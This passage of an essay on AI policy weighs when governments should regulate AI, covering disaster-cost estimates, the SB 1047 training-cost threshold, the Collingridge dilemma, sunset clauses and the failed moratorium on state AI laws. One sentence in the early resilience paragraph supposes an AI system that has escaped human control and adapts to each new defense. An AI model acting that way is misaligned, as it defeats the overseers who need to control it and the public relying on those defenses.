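Governments could also estimate the costs of possible AI disasters before they happen. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough, but they could show which losses nobody is prepared to pay for.

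The weakness of this position is that organizational delays may hold back defenders more than attackers. A hospital might take months to approve a software update, while a criminal can use a new model the day it is released. Resilience would also offer less protection against a system that had escaped human control and could adapt to each new defense.

### Waiting too long or acting too soon

The main objection to waiting is that the danger may arrive before a regulator is ready. Winter and Bullock agree, so they want to start building capacity now. Suppose Congress needs one year to pass a law and an agency needs two more to become competent. A government that did nothing until the danger was clear would need three years to respond. One that had already built expertise would need one year, and one that had also passed a law granting conditional powers could act immediately. One year may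 be optimistic for Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

The main objection to acting early is that the first rules tend to persist even when they turn out to be wrong. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed another bill to change the $100 million threshold.

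This is half of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can still shape it but don't know enough about its effects. By the time they know enough, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Bova and colleagues expect AI regulators to face the same problem.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency update definitions such as "frontier model" without a new law. Congress could also make early rules expire unless it renewed them, though useful rules can expire too. A federal program that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorism lapsed in July 2023 because Congress didn't renew it.

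A decision not to regulate can also persist. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on most state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock argue that, had the ban passed, Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or replace the state laws with federal ones.

A reporting duty that stays in force after it is outdated wastes some staff time, but an outdated licensing rule could keep useful models off the market for years. That is a good reason to adopt reporting duties early and be more careful about licensing.
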